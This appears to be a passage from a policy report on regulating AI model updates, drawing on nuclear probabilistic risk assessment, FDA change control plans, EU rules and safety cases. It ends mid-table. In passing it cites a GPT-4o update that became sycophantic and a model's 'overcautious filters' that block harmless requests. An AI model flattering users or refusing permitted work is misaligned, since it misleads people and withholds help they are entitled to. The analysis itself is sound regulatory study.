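California lets each developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a similar question whenever a company wants to change a nuclear plant. The plant's operator calculates how much the change would raise the yearly chance of a severe accident, and the NRC compares the increase with published limits. The NRC took more than twenty years to rely on such calculations this much, and it still does not base decisions on them alone.

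### From the Reactor Safety Study to a decision rule

The calculations go back to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed. Severe accidents were too rare to count, so his team worked out their frequency from events that happen more often. The team listed what could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and traced the failures that could follow. They then multiplied the probabilities, using records of how often pumps, valves and people fail, and concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

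Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but thought the uncertainty ranges around its estimates were much too narrow. Data on many failures were scarce, and the study team had no good way to estimate human error or the chance that a single cause would disable several machines at once. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the figure for overall risk as reliable.

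In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The accident renewed interest in the study's method, although one accident is weak evidence for a ranking of dangers.

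In 1986 the NRC set safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than about 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. In 1995 it decided to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA, the formal name for these calculations) in all its work as far as methods and data allowed, alongside its traditional engineering rules. It issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in August 1998 and gave public notice of it in *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998). The latest version is the third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Operators may use a method other than the guide's if they can justify it.

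### Two measures and three regions

The guide uses two measures. Core damage frequency is how often, on average, accidents would damage the core. Large early release frequency covers only accidents that would release radioactive material before emergency measures, such as evacuation, could take effect. The first stands in for the risk of later cancer deaths among the public, and the second for the risk of early deaths.

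A risk model produces these figures by adding up the frequencies of a large number of accident sequences. As an invented example of one sequence, suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Both backup diesel generators then fail with a probability of 0.002, and operators fail to restore power in time with a probability of 0.1. This sequence would damage the core 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 times a year, or 6 times in a million years.

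The operator now wants permission to keep a generator out of service longer for repairs. This would raise the probability that both generators are unavailable from 0.002 to 0.0023, which would increase the frequency of the sequence by 0.9 per million years, to 6.9.

The NRC sorts such increases into three regions. The table gives its limits in events per million years of operating one reactor.

| Region | Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | Treatment |
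|---|---|---|---|
| III | Under 1 | Under 0.1 | The NRC considers the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's absolute risk |
| II | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | The NRC considers the change only if the plant's absolute risk is below 100 for core damage and 10 for releases |
| I | Over 10 | Over 1 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

A change must pass on both measures, and it passes automatically on any measure it clearly lowers. The repair request falls in Region III for core damage, just under the limit. Even in Region III, the NRC will object if there are signs that the plant's absolute risk is well above 100, because the operator should then be looking for ways to reduce that risk.

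The limits on absolute risk are strict, but the risk they allow is not negligible. If 100 reactors each averaged 100 core damage accidents per million years, we would expect one accident a century among them.

The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk and still kept plants above the legal minimum of safety. It allows only small increases because the estimates are uncertain and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

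The NRC deliberately blurs the lines between the regions, so it may approve a change slightly over a line or question one slightly under it. But in programmes where operators approve their own changes, they must treat a result over the line as a failure, and can then ask the NRC to review it. AI developers nearly always approve their own updates, so the strict line is more relevant to them.

### Conditions that apply whatever the numbers show

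Keeping any increase in risk small is only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the operator explicitly asks for an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth and sufficient safety margins, and the operator should monitor its effects afterwards.

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. A nuclear plant's layers include a sturdy design that makes accidents rarer, systems that protect the core if something goes wrong, a containment building, and emergency plans for people nearby. The guide lists seven considerations for checking that a change keeps these layers effective, including whether one cause could now defeat several layers, whether staff have new opportunities for error, and whether the plant relies too much on procedures to make up for weaker equipment.

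Suppose an operator wants to remove an automatic valve and have staff close a manual one instead. The operator's risk model might show an increase of 0.2 per million years, well inside Region III. The NRC could still refuse, because the plant would depend on people to do what equipment used to do.

The operator cannot rely on the risk model alone to show that the plant's layers of protection are still in balance, because those layers are partly there to protect against failures that nobody has foreseen, which the model cannot include.

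An operator may combine several changes in one request, so that reductions in risk from some offset increases from others. However, it should not use a lower risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset a higher risk from fairly likely ones, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. The total risk might look the same, but the likelier accidents would become more frequent.

### Small changes without approval

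Asking the NRC to approve every new pump or procedure would be impractical. A separate rule, section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, lets operators make many changes themselves. The rule is titled *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

Under this rule, a change is anything that affects a function the plant's design relies on, the way staff perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. A new procedure can therefore count as a change even if the equipment stays the same. California's law does not settle whether different tools or filters count as a change if the AI model stays the same.

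The operator compares the change with its safety analysis report, the document that describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. It needs approval if the change would do any of the following:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
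3. make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result
4. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
5. depart from the approved method of analysis.

(The rule divides these into eight criteria.) An operator also needs approval if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence.

The text does not put a number on "minimal", but several of the criteria can be applied without one. For example, an operator can often tell that a change makes a new type of accident possible without knowing how likely that accident is.

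The last criterion covers changes of method, which also moved METR's time horizons. Under section 50.59, an operator needs approval to switch to a new calculation method, such as one that makes its plant look safer, unless the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use. A smaller adjustment to the existing method needs no approval if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

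The operator must write down why each change did not need approval. It must also send the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation at least every 24 months. It must keep the records of changes to the plant itself until its licence ends. An inspector can therefore examine the reasoning years later, including for changes the operator considered minor.

The rule may soon become more flexible. In 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators use numerical risk results to show that an increase in the frequency of accidents or malfunctions is no more than minimal. Operators could also change more of their methods without review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking those methods and measuring their uncertainty. The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order requiring the NRC to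 overhaul its regulations.

### Parameters, models and missing pieces

The NRC's companion guide on uncertainty is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). It concentrates on uncertainty from lack of knowledge, because the probabilities in a risk model already represent chance. It divides this uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

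Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the model, such as how often a type of valve sticks. Analysts give each number a probability distribution and run the distributions through the model, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks. The NRC then compares the mean of the result with its limits, so a plant whose failure rates are poorly known will tend to have a higher mean than one with the same best guesses and better data.

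Analysts have to take care when several components share one estimate. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to stick, and the mean probability for each is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. But if this type of valve sticks three times as often as the analysts think, that is true of both valves. The correct mean is

E[p²] = (E[p])² × exp(σ²)

if the sticking probability p has a lognormal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, σ is about 1.40, and the mean comes to 7.1 in a million, seven times the simple product. Analysts of AI risk can make the same mistake when they use one under-elicited test to estimate several steps of an attack.

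Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something. For example, the seals on the pumps that circulate cooling water may leak if they lose cooling, and models differ on how much. Analysts usually choose one model and then check whether another would have changed the decision. They can skip this check if they use a consensus model, meaning one with a published basis that experts have reviewed and widely adopted. The field of AI risk has no consensus models yet.

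Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. A plant may know that its model omits earthquakes, for example, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. The operator can then extend the model or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing part could not affect the decision. The effect of unknown gaps cannot be calculated, so the NRC relies on safety margins and defence in depth.

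### Sensitivity studies near a limit

The amount of evidence that the NRC expects depends on how close the result is to the limit. Drouin and colleagues describe four situations.

| Mean result | What the NRC's staff expect |
|---|---|
| About a tenth of the limit or less | A qualitative argument may be enough, and staff generally do not audit the model |
| Within about a factor of ten of the limit, but not near it | Staff look more closely at what independent reviewers found, but an audit is unlikely |
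| Slightly below or above the limit | The operator supplies a quantitative analysis and extra protective measures, and staff probably audit the model |
| Clearly above the limit | Staff typically reject the change unless it lowers the plant's overall risk, and audit the model in more depth |

Near the limit, the operator has to look for assumptions that could change the decision. It is expected to test only alternatives that experts broadly accept and whose technical basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's. For each one, it should either show that the result still meets the guidelines or explain why the alternative does not apply to its plant. If the result no longer meets them, the operator can add protective measures or closer monitoring.

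The repair request needs this treatment because its increase of 0.9 is close to the limit of 1. The probability that operators fail to restore power in time depends on how long the plant's batteries last, and Drouin and colleagues suggest testing a battery life 50% shorter than the model assumes. If that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.15, the change would add 1.35 instead of 0.9 and would fall in Region II. The operator would then have to show that the plant's absolute risk was below 100 per million years. If that risk was 30 before the change, it would be about 34 in this test, so the change could still go ahead.

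A quicker approach is to assume that operators always fail to restore power. The change would then add 9 per million years, and the absolute risk would be 93. Both figures are within Region II's limits, so the operators' performance in this sequence could not move the change into Region I. The company running the plant can spend its effort on other assumptions.

This shortcut can fail if analysts test doubtful assumptions one at a time. Outside power and the diesel generators back each other up, so an error in the estimate for one matters more if the other is also wrong. Drouin and colleagues recommend testing such linked assumptions together. They also warn against multiplying a number by 2, 5 or 10 out of habit, since the result means little unless the analyst can explain why the true value might be that far off.

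An operator can also redesign the change to avoid the uncertainty. If its risk model does not cover accidents during shutdown, it can limit the change to equipment that plays no part in them. An AI developer could similarly limit a new tool to users and tasks it has already assessed.

### How often plants update their risk models

Most US plants have no fixed date for updating their risk models. When an operator uses a model to support a request, the NRC expects the model to represent the plant at that time, including earlier changes.

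Two groups of plants have deadlines for reviewing or upgrading their risk models. Plants with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must upgrade their models every four years under section 50.71(h) of the NRC's regulations. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are examples. Plants that use risk results to relax the requirements on less important equipment must review plant changes and operating experience, and update the model as appropriate, at least once every two refuelling outages. That usually means every three or four years.

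These intervals suit machines that change slowly. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, a developer would launch about 60 models in four years.

### Ten changes of just under one in a million

Suppose the operator of the example plant makes ten changes, each adding 0.9 core damage accidents per million years. Each change, judged alone, falls in Region III, so the operator does not normally have to calculate the plant's absolute risk. The table compares the changes with the original plant.

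| Changes made | Total increase per million years | Absolute risk per million years | Region if judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 30.9 | III |
| 2 | 1.8 | 31.8 | II |
| 10 | 9.0 | 39.0 | II |
| 12 | 10.8 | 40.8 | I |

After ten changes, the plant's absolute risk is 30% higher. A single request for all ten would require proof of that risk, and twelve changes would normally be too many for one request.

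If the plant had begun at 95 instead of 30, the sixth change would take it over 100. Each of the ten changes, assessed on its own, could still fall in Region III unless something alerted the NRC to the plant's high absolute risk.

The table assumes that the increases can be added together, which may not be true. For example, an accident might happen 0.9 times in a million years and require two different pumps to fail. Doubling the failure probability of either pump adds 0.9 accidents per million years. Doubling both makes the accident four times as frequent and adds 2.7, which is 50% more than the 1.8 expected from adding the separate increases. The adjustments in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 also did more harm together than separately.

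The NRC deals with accumulated risk mainly by requiring operators to account for earlier changes. The risk model should already include them. If some are missing, the operator must list each missing change that it has submitted for review, along with the calculated increase in risk, any qualitative arguments that supported the change, and any protective measures the operator promised. For a combined request, the operator must also compare the total increase with the limits. When a result is close to a limit, the operator must discuss the cumulative effect of past changes and the trend in the plant's risk.

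The guide does not set a numerical limit on the sum of separate increases. Once the operator has built the ten changes into its model, the plant's risk is 39 and the next increase is measured from there. At 0.9 each, the plant could make 77 changes in total before its absolute risk passed 100. The baseline in section 50.59 also moves, because the safety analysis report is treated as including changes the operator has already made. The NRC contains the accumulated increase through its staff's judgement and the limit on absolute risk. Chained comparisons between AI models have the same weakness, because each small increase becomes part of the next baseline.

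### What AI developers lack

Nuclear regulators cannot confirm their limits by counting accidents either. After N years without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the frequency is below about 3/N per year. Showing that core damage happens fewer than 100 times in a million reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 300 years with 100 reactors.

Component failure rates are much easier to measure. Showing that a type of valve sticks less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If 100 plants each test ten such valves four times a year, they reach that number in nine months. The NRC trusts its estimates largely because of such data, although even nuclear analysts have little data on many of the rarer failures in their models.

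An AI developer can test few parts in this way. It can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but only for the attacks it tries, and attackers look for others. Unlike a stuck valve, which usually affects only one plant, a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them.

Data on AI systems also go out of date faster. A nuclear plant may use the same make of valve for decades, so old test results still apply. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks has to show each time that its old results are still relevant.

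The third difference is that all the accidents in the NRC's core damage measure end in the same physical event, and engineers have spent half a century listing the ways it can happen. AI risk covers harms as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some of the ways they could happen may not be on anyone's list. The nuclear method is also weakest on software and organisations, where much of the risk from AI arises. Drouin and colleagues name digital control systems as an example of equipment whose failure modes experts do not fully understand, and the NRC accepts that its models cannot yet measure the effect of how well an organisation is run.

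Anthropic's risk estimates for novel biological weapons spanned a factor of 400, while the boundaries between the NRC's three regions are only a factor of ten apart. An increase in risk known that poorly could fall in any of the three, so the NRC's numerical limits cannot be applied to AI.

### What carries over without precise numbers

AI developers could most easily adopt the criteria in section 50.59 that depend on the kind of change rather than the size of the increase in risk. An update that gives a model a tool for running commands on other computers makes a new type of accident possible, so it would need a review even if nobody could estimate the added risk. Replacing the main capability evaluation would also require a review, because it would change the method behind the developer's risk estimate.

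Worst-case assumptions are also useful when estimates are rough. If a model would pose an acceptable risk with its filter switched off, the developer does not need to prove how well the filter works. Otherwise, most of the testing should focus on the filter.

The checks for common causes would have been useful at Anthropic, where one mistaken setting both caused a filter to be missing and removed the means of noticing. A reviewer can find such a link without estimating a probability, by using a diagram of the system and asking what each setting controls.

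Developers could also follow the NRC's advice on introducing changes. When uncertainty is high, the NRC expects a slower, phased approach, with monitoring that can detect declining performance well before it threatens the public. An AI developer could release an update to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready to restore. This would help mainly with problems that show up in ordinary use, since a rare catastrophic misuse might not appear in a small trial.

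The exemption for very small increases should be the last part of this approach to be applied to AI, if it is applied at all. The NRC can skip calculating total risk for a Region III change because it has already licensed the plant on the basis of a full safety analysis, and because engineers can usually bound the effect of a small change to a pump. An AI developer with no full safety analysis and no way to bound the effect of an update would be claiming that the increase in risk is small without knowing either the increase or the total.

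## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

A nuclear operator decides whether a change needs approval after planning it. Medical device manufacturers can seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) much earlier. When they first apply to sell a device, they can also describe future changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA agrees, changes that pass those tests can go ahead without another application.

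### Why learning software needed its own route

Manufacturers generally have to send the FDA a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pump that stays the same for years, but software that learns from data could improve with every new batch of patient records, and each significant improvement would need its own submission. A manufacturer might well leave an outdated model in use to avoid the paperwork.

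The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change consistent with an authorised plan no longer needs a new submission. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended.

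The FDA advises manufacturers on writing these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 version keeps the same three parts. Manufacturers don't have to follow this advice, but they must follow a plan once it is authorised. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

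### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping this list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include better accuracy from retraining on more data of the same kind, compatibility with another make of scanner, and better performance for a group of patients the device already covers. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

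The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, the results a change must achieve before release. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the new version. The FDA also expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. This double comparison would reveal a series of small losses, but the EU code does not include one.

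In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do together. This assessment should bring out problems like the one with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which combined adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. The manufacturer has to consider combinations before making any of the changes, but it can only cover changes it has listed.

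### When a change misses a criterion

The FDA gives a hypothetical example of an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the monitor's model to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires a significant fall in false alarms, and sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the monitor detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

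The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original monitor detects 90% of cases and the margin for lost sensitivity is three points. The retrained monitor gives a third fewer false alarms but detects 89% of cases. If the test covered 800 cases and the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.6, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the loss of sensitivity was below about 2.6 points, so the update would pass. With only 300 cases, the upper limit would be about 3.6 points and the update would fail, even though nurses might welcome fewer false alarms.

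If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the result and keep the change out of the device. It can repeat the test only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file.

Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep testing a worse version until it passed by chance. A version that truly loses three points of sensitivity has a 5% chance of passing such a test. If the manufacturer could repeat the test ten times with new patients, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. A similar problem arises when developers retrain the model slightly after each failure and retest it on the same data, because they gradually learn which changes raise the score. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. AI developers who run the same capability evaluation on every version face the same problem.

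### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it together with a plan for changes to the software. One document in the plan defines the types of change allowed, and another sets out how to develop, test and control them. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to the diagnostic model under this plan.

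The plan set these criteria for the update:

- The new version had to meet the same overall targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears) as the original device.
- No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.
- Before release, the new version had to be non-inferior to the previous one for subgroups of patients.

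Under the FDA's guidance, a miss on any performance target should have kept the old version in use.

The fixed targets and the comparison with the previous version catch different problems. Suppose the sensitivity target is 70% and the current version achieves 80%. An update that achieved 74% would meet the target but be clearly worse than the version doctors already had. Subgroups need separate checks because overall figures can hide a decline in one group. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% for a tenth of patients and stayed the same for everyone else, the overall figure would fall by only two points. Comparing subgroup results with those of the original device as well would catch small losses that add up over several updates.

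### What falls outside a plan

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA thinks it should rarely change the conditions or patients the device is for, because the effects are too hard to judge in advance. Plans can be narrow, as in the FDA's hypothetical examples.

| Device | Planned change | Later change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Use on phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use on two such phones | No |
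| Skin lesion software | The same | Use with a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | The same | A version for patients instead of doctors | Yes |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan | Yes |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs as well | Yes |

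The ventilator example is the strictest. The manufacturer made the planned change and departed from the plan only in how it decided which answers were correct, but the plan no longer covered the change. Nuclear operators likewise need approval to depart from an approved method of analysis. Changing a device's plan also generally requires a new submission.

The label should inform users that the device uses machine learning, has an authorised plan for changes, and may change in performance, inputs or use. The FDA recommends that after an update the label describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The label should leave out planned changes that the manufacturer has not yet made, since these could mislead users. Public summaries of the device should cover the planned changes, the tests and the required results.

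Section 515C also limits which version of a device can serve as the baseline for comparison. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. According to the official text on govinfo, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan, can serve as a predicate. A competitor therefore can't rely on a version that the FDA never reviewed directly. A modified version can become a predicate only if the FDA clears it in a later submission.

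### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan for changes approved in advance. Fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans only that December, so manufacturers wrote them while the guidance was still a draft.

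There is less evidence on quality, and it concerns the devices' public summaries more than the plans themselves. Of the 168 summaries, 45.8% reported patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. The FDA wants test data to represent the people who will use a device, and subgroup criteria like Fibresolve's depend on such data. For most devices, outsiders cannot tell from the summary whether the original tests met that standard, so they have little to compare an update with.

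### The same idea in EU law

The EU AI Act applies a similar rule to high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices as well as software for screening job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after it goes on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

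Unlike California's law, the Act also defines "substantial modification". A change qualifies if it affects the system's compliance and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor intended purpose needs no new assessment. These rules will not apply before December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

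The EU differs from the US mainly in who approves the plan. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts the US, which leaves such decisions to sector agencies, with the EU, which relies on the Act. The FDA reviews every plan before it takes effect. Under the Act, an independent body assesses many medical devices, but a provider of recruitment software normally assesses its own product and so approves its own list of planned changes.

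### Could a plan work for a general-purpose model?

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asked for comments by October 19 and proposed no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency named plans as one possible way to manage certain anticipated changes. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

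The company selling a device may not control changes to it. If a hospital chatbot runs on another company's model, that company can update the model whenever it likes, and the chatbot's manufacturer cannot include a change it doesn't know about in its plan. The FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes and suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers could describe their models to the agency. The file would include "update notification commitments", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

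Another difficulty is deciding what the acceptance criteria should be. Lenz (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026) points out that they should follow from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose answers vary. She thinks this question should be settled before testing methods are discussed. She is also sceptical about the proposed trade between early evidence and later monitoring, which the agency has suggested before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to accept.

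Even a good criterion needs a reliable way to score open-ended answers. Manufacturers can have one language model grade another's output, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans sets no standard of accuracy for such a judge. The paper proposes that when a judge selects an update, the manufacturer should also document an independent clinical evaluation. Otherwise an update could pass only because the judge scores it highly.

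Of the changes AI developers make to their systems, an improved safeguard, such as a refined version of Claude Fable 5's overcautious filters, fits a plan best. The intensive-care monitor's criteria could apply almost unchanged, with harmless requests blocked in place of false alarms and dangerous requests caught in place of unstable patients detected. The developer could commit in advance to releasing a new filter only if it blocks significantly fewer harmless requests than the original and catches nearly as many dangerous ones.

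Unlike patients using a monitor, attackers look for a filter's blind spots, so the developer would need to add new attacks to the test set and use a much smaller margin than a monitor needs.

A plan could also allow more computing per answer if the developer stated the maximum it would offer and tested the model's dangerous abilities at that level. The plan could reasonably cover a cheaper version of an existing model too, and the criteria could come from the EU code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

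Plans don't work for changes whose main effects nobody can list beforehand. One of the FDA's examples comes close to this. A manufacturer retrains the intensive-care monitor to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity doesn't improve, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict that a patient will become unstable. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

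In medicine, the need for that submission depends closely on what the manufacturer claims the device can do. A hospital buys a monitor for the purpose on its label, and an ability that nobody uses does little harm. But criminals can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer did not intend. If retraining makes such a model better at finding software flaws, the added risk exists from the day of release, even if the developer does not mention the ability or know about it.

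A new flagship model brings many changes of this kind at once, and the criteria cover only the listed abilities. GPT-4o's April update would probably have met the criteria in a plan written by the same staff, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Each plan also covers only one authorised device, so a developer that launches a model every three or four weeks would need new plans about as often as it would otherwise need new assessments.

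The FDA's monitor example suggests a useful limit on the changes that a plan can cover. If testing reveals an ability that the plan does not list, the developer should stop relying on the plan and reassess the system, even if the update has met every criterion. The monitor's manufacturer noticed the new ability by chance, so developers would need to test for abilities beyond those listed.

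## What a regulator could require for each update, with a worked report

A plan approved in advance covers only the changes a developer can foresee. For any other update, a regulator has to find out before the next one arrives whether the earlier risk estimate still holds. Several recent proposals describe what a developer could file for this purpose. None is a complete form, but a regulator can build one by combining them with the methods in the cases so far.

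### Safety cases that stay current

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The main claim might be that a model cannot give criminals serious help with hacking. Narrower claims support it, each backed by evidence such as a test result.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI developers write safety cases, but left open when and how to update them after deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recalls a 2008 criticism of "safety case shelf-ware" in older industries, meaning cases that were written and then not updated. It argues that maintaining a case throughout a system's life is among the most basic principles of safety engineering.

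A dynamic safety case is one that its owner revises as evidence arrives. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the idea to the safety researchers Denney, Pai and Habli. The usual method is to tie each claim to an indicator, a measurement with an acceptable range, and to require a review of the claim if the measurement leaves that range. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems, already requires such indicators. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports that Borg and colleagues combined a safety case for the automotive system SMIRK with a monitor that detects inputs unlike its training data.

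An AI developer could claim, for example, that its biological filter checks all outside traffic, and measure daily the share of conversations the filter has examined. At Anthropic, a mistaken setting kept the filter off contractors' conversations for 11 months. The measured share would have been below 100% from the first day, but only if someone had counted the contractors' platforms as outside traffic, which Anthropic had overlooked.

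*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for updates whose main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this with a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within limits declared beforehand, and a record of who approved the release. The comparison is weak because it only has to show no statistically significant decline in safety, which is easier with a small test. The paper's template for comparing an AI system with an existing process is better because it asks for a non-inferiority test.

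Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and the method is less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. Since no safety case can rule out unknown risks, relying on one may create a false sense of safety. Regulators therefore have good reason to treat a current safety case as a record of what the developer believes and why, and to keep separate rules for when the developer must reassess the risks.

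### What is law and what is only proposed

In November 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee wants a bill that would make developers of designated high-risk systems reassess them after material changes in "capabilities, safeguards or use". A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could demand independent verification of safety claims, delay a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

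The committee's three grounds are broader than some developers' own. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind promises to do a further assessment of a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An update that only loosened a filter would meet neither condition.

The UK government has asked for less than the committee wants. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also wants international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

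Other proposals address what should count as a trigger. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) combines triggers for capability, for drift in behaviour, and for changes to a component such as a filter. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a company starting to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The paper offers one report format designed to meet requirements in California, New York and the EU.

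| Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the risk report when its justification is materially undermined | In force in the EU for companies that signed the code; others must show compliance in another way |
| Publish a report for a substantially modified model | Law in California; New York's begins in January 2027 |
| Reassess after material changes in capabilities, safeguards or use | Proposed by the UK committee |
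| Keep a safety case current | Proposed by researchers for AI models |
| State an interval for the change in risk, with a sensitivity analysis | Not required by any of these AI rules |

The last row shows the largest gap. Ziosi and colleagues list the presentation of risk estimates as an open problem, and their paper deliberately proposes no solution. An estimate should help people make decisions while representing the uncertainty and the different ways harm could occur. The EU code gives only high-level examples.

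A filing also has to refer to the system that people use. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on 29 questions about how they disclose changes, and the average score was 44% of the maximum. All nine gave their models dated or versioned names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. A regulator should therefore require each tested version to have a permanent identifier that is never reused.

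### A three-way rule

A regulator could sort updates into three groups. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests something similar for robots, with targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluation of the whole system after changes that affect its physical authority or exposure to hazards.

The version below measures the change from the last full assessment, so that a series of increases cannot pass just because each one is small. It uses the invented cyber example, with a limit of $50 million of expected harm a year. Suppose expected harm was $34 million at the last full assessment, and two small updates since then have raised it by 5% to $36 million. A 45% rise from $34 million would reach the limit. The rule takes effect at a 25% rise, which leaves a safety margin.

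| Result | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No action | All of these hold: the chance that harm has risen by more than 25% since the last full assessment is below 5%; expected harm is under the limit; the update makes no new kind of harm possible | Records the change and its reasoning, then releases |
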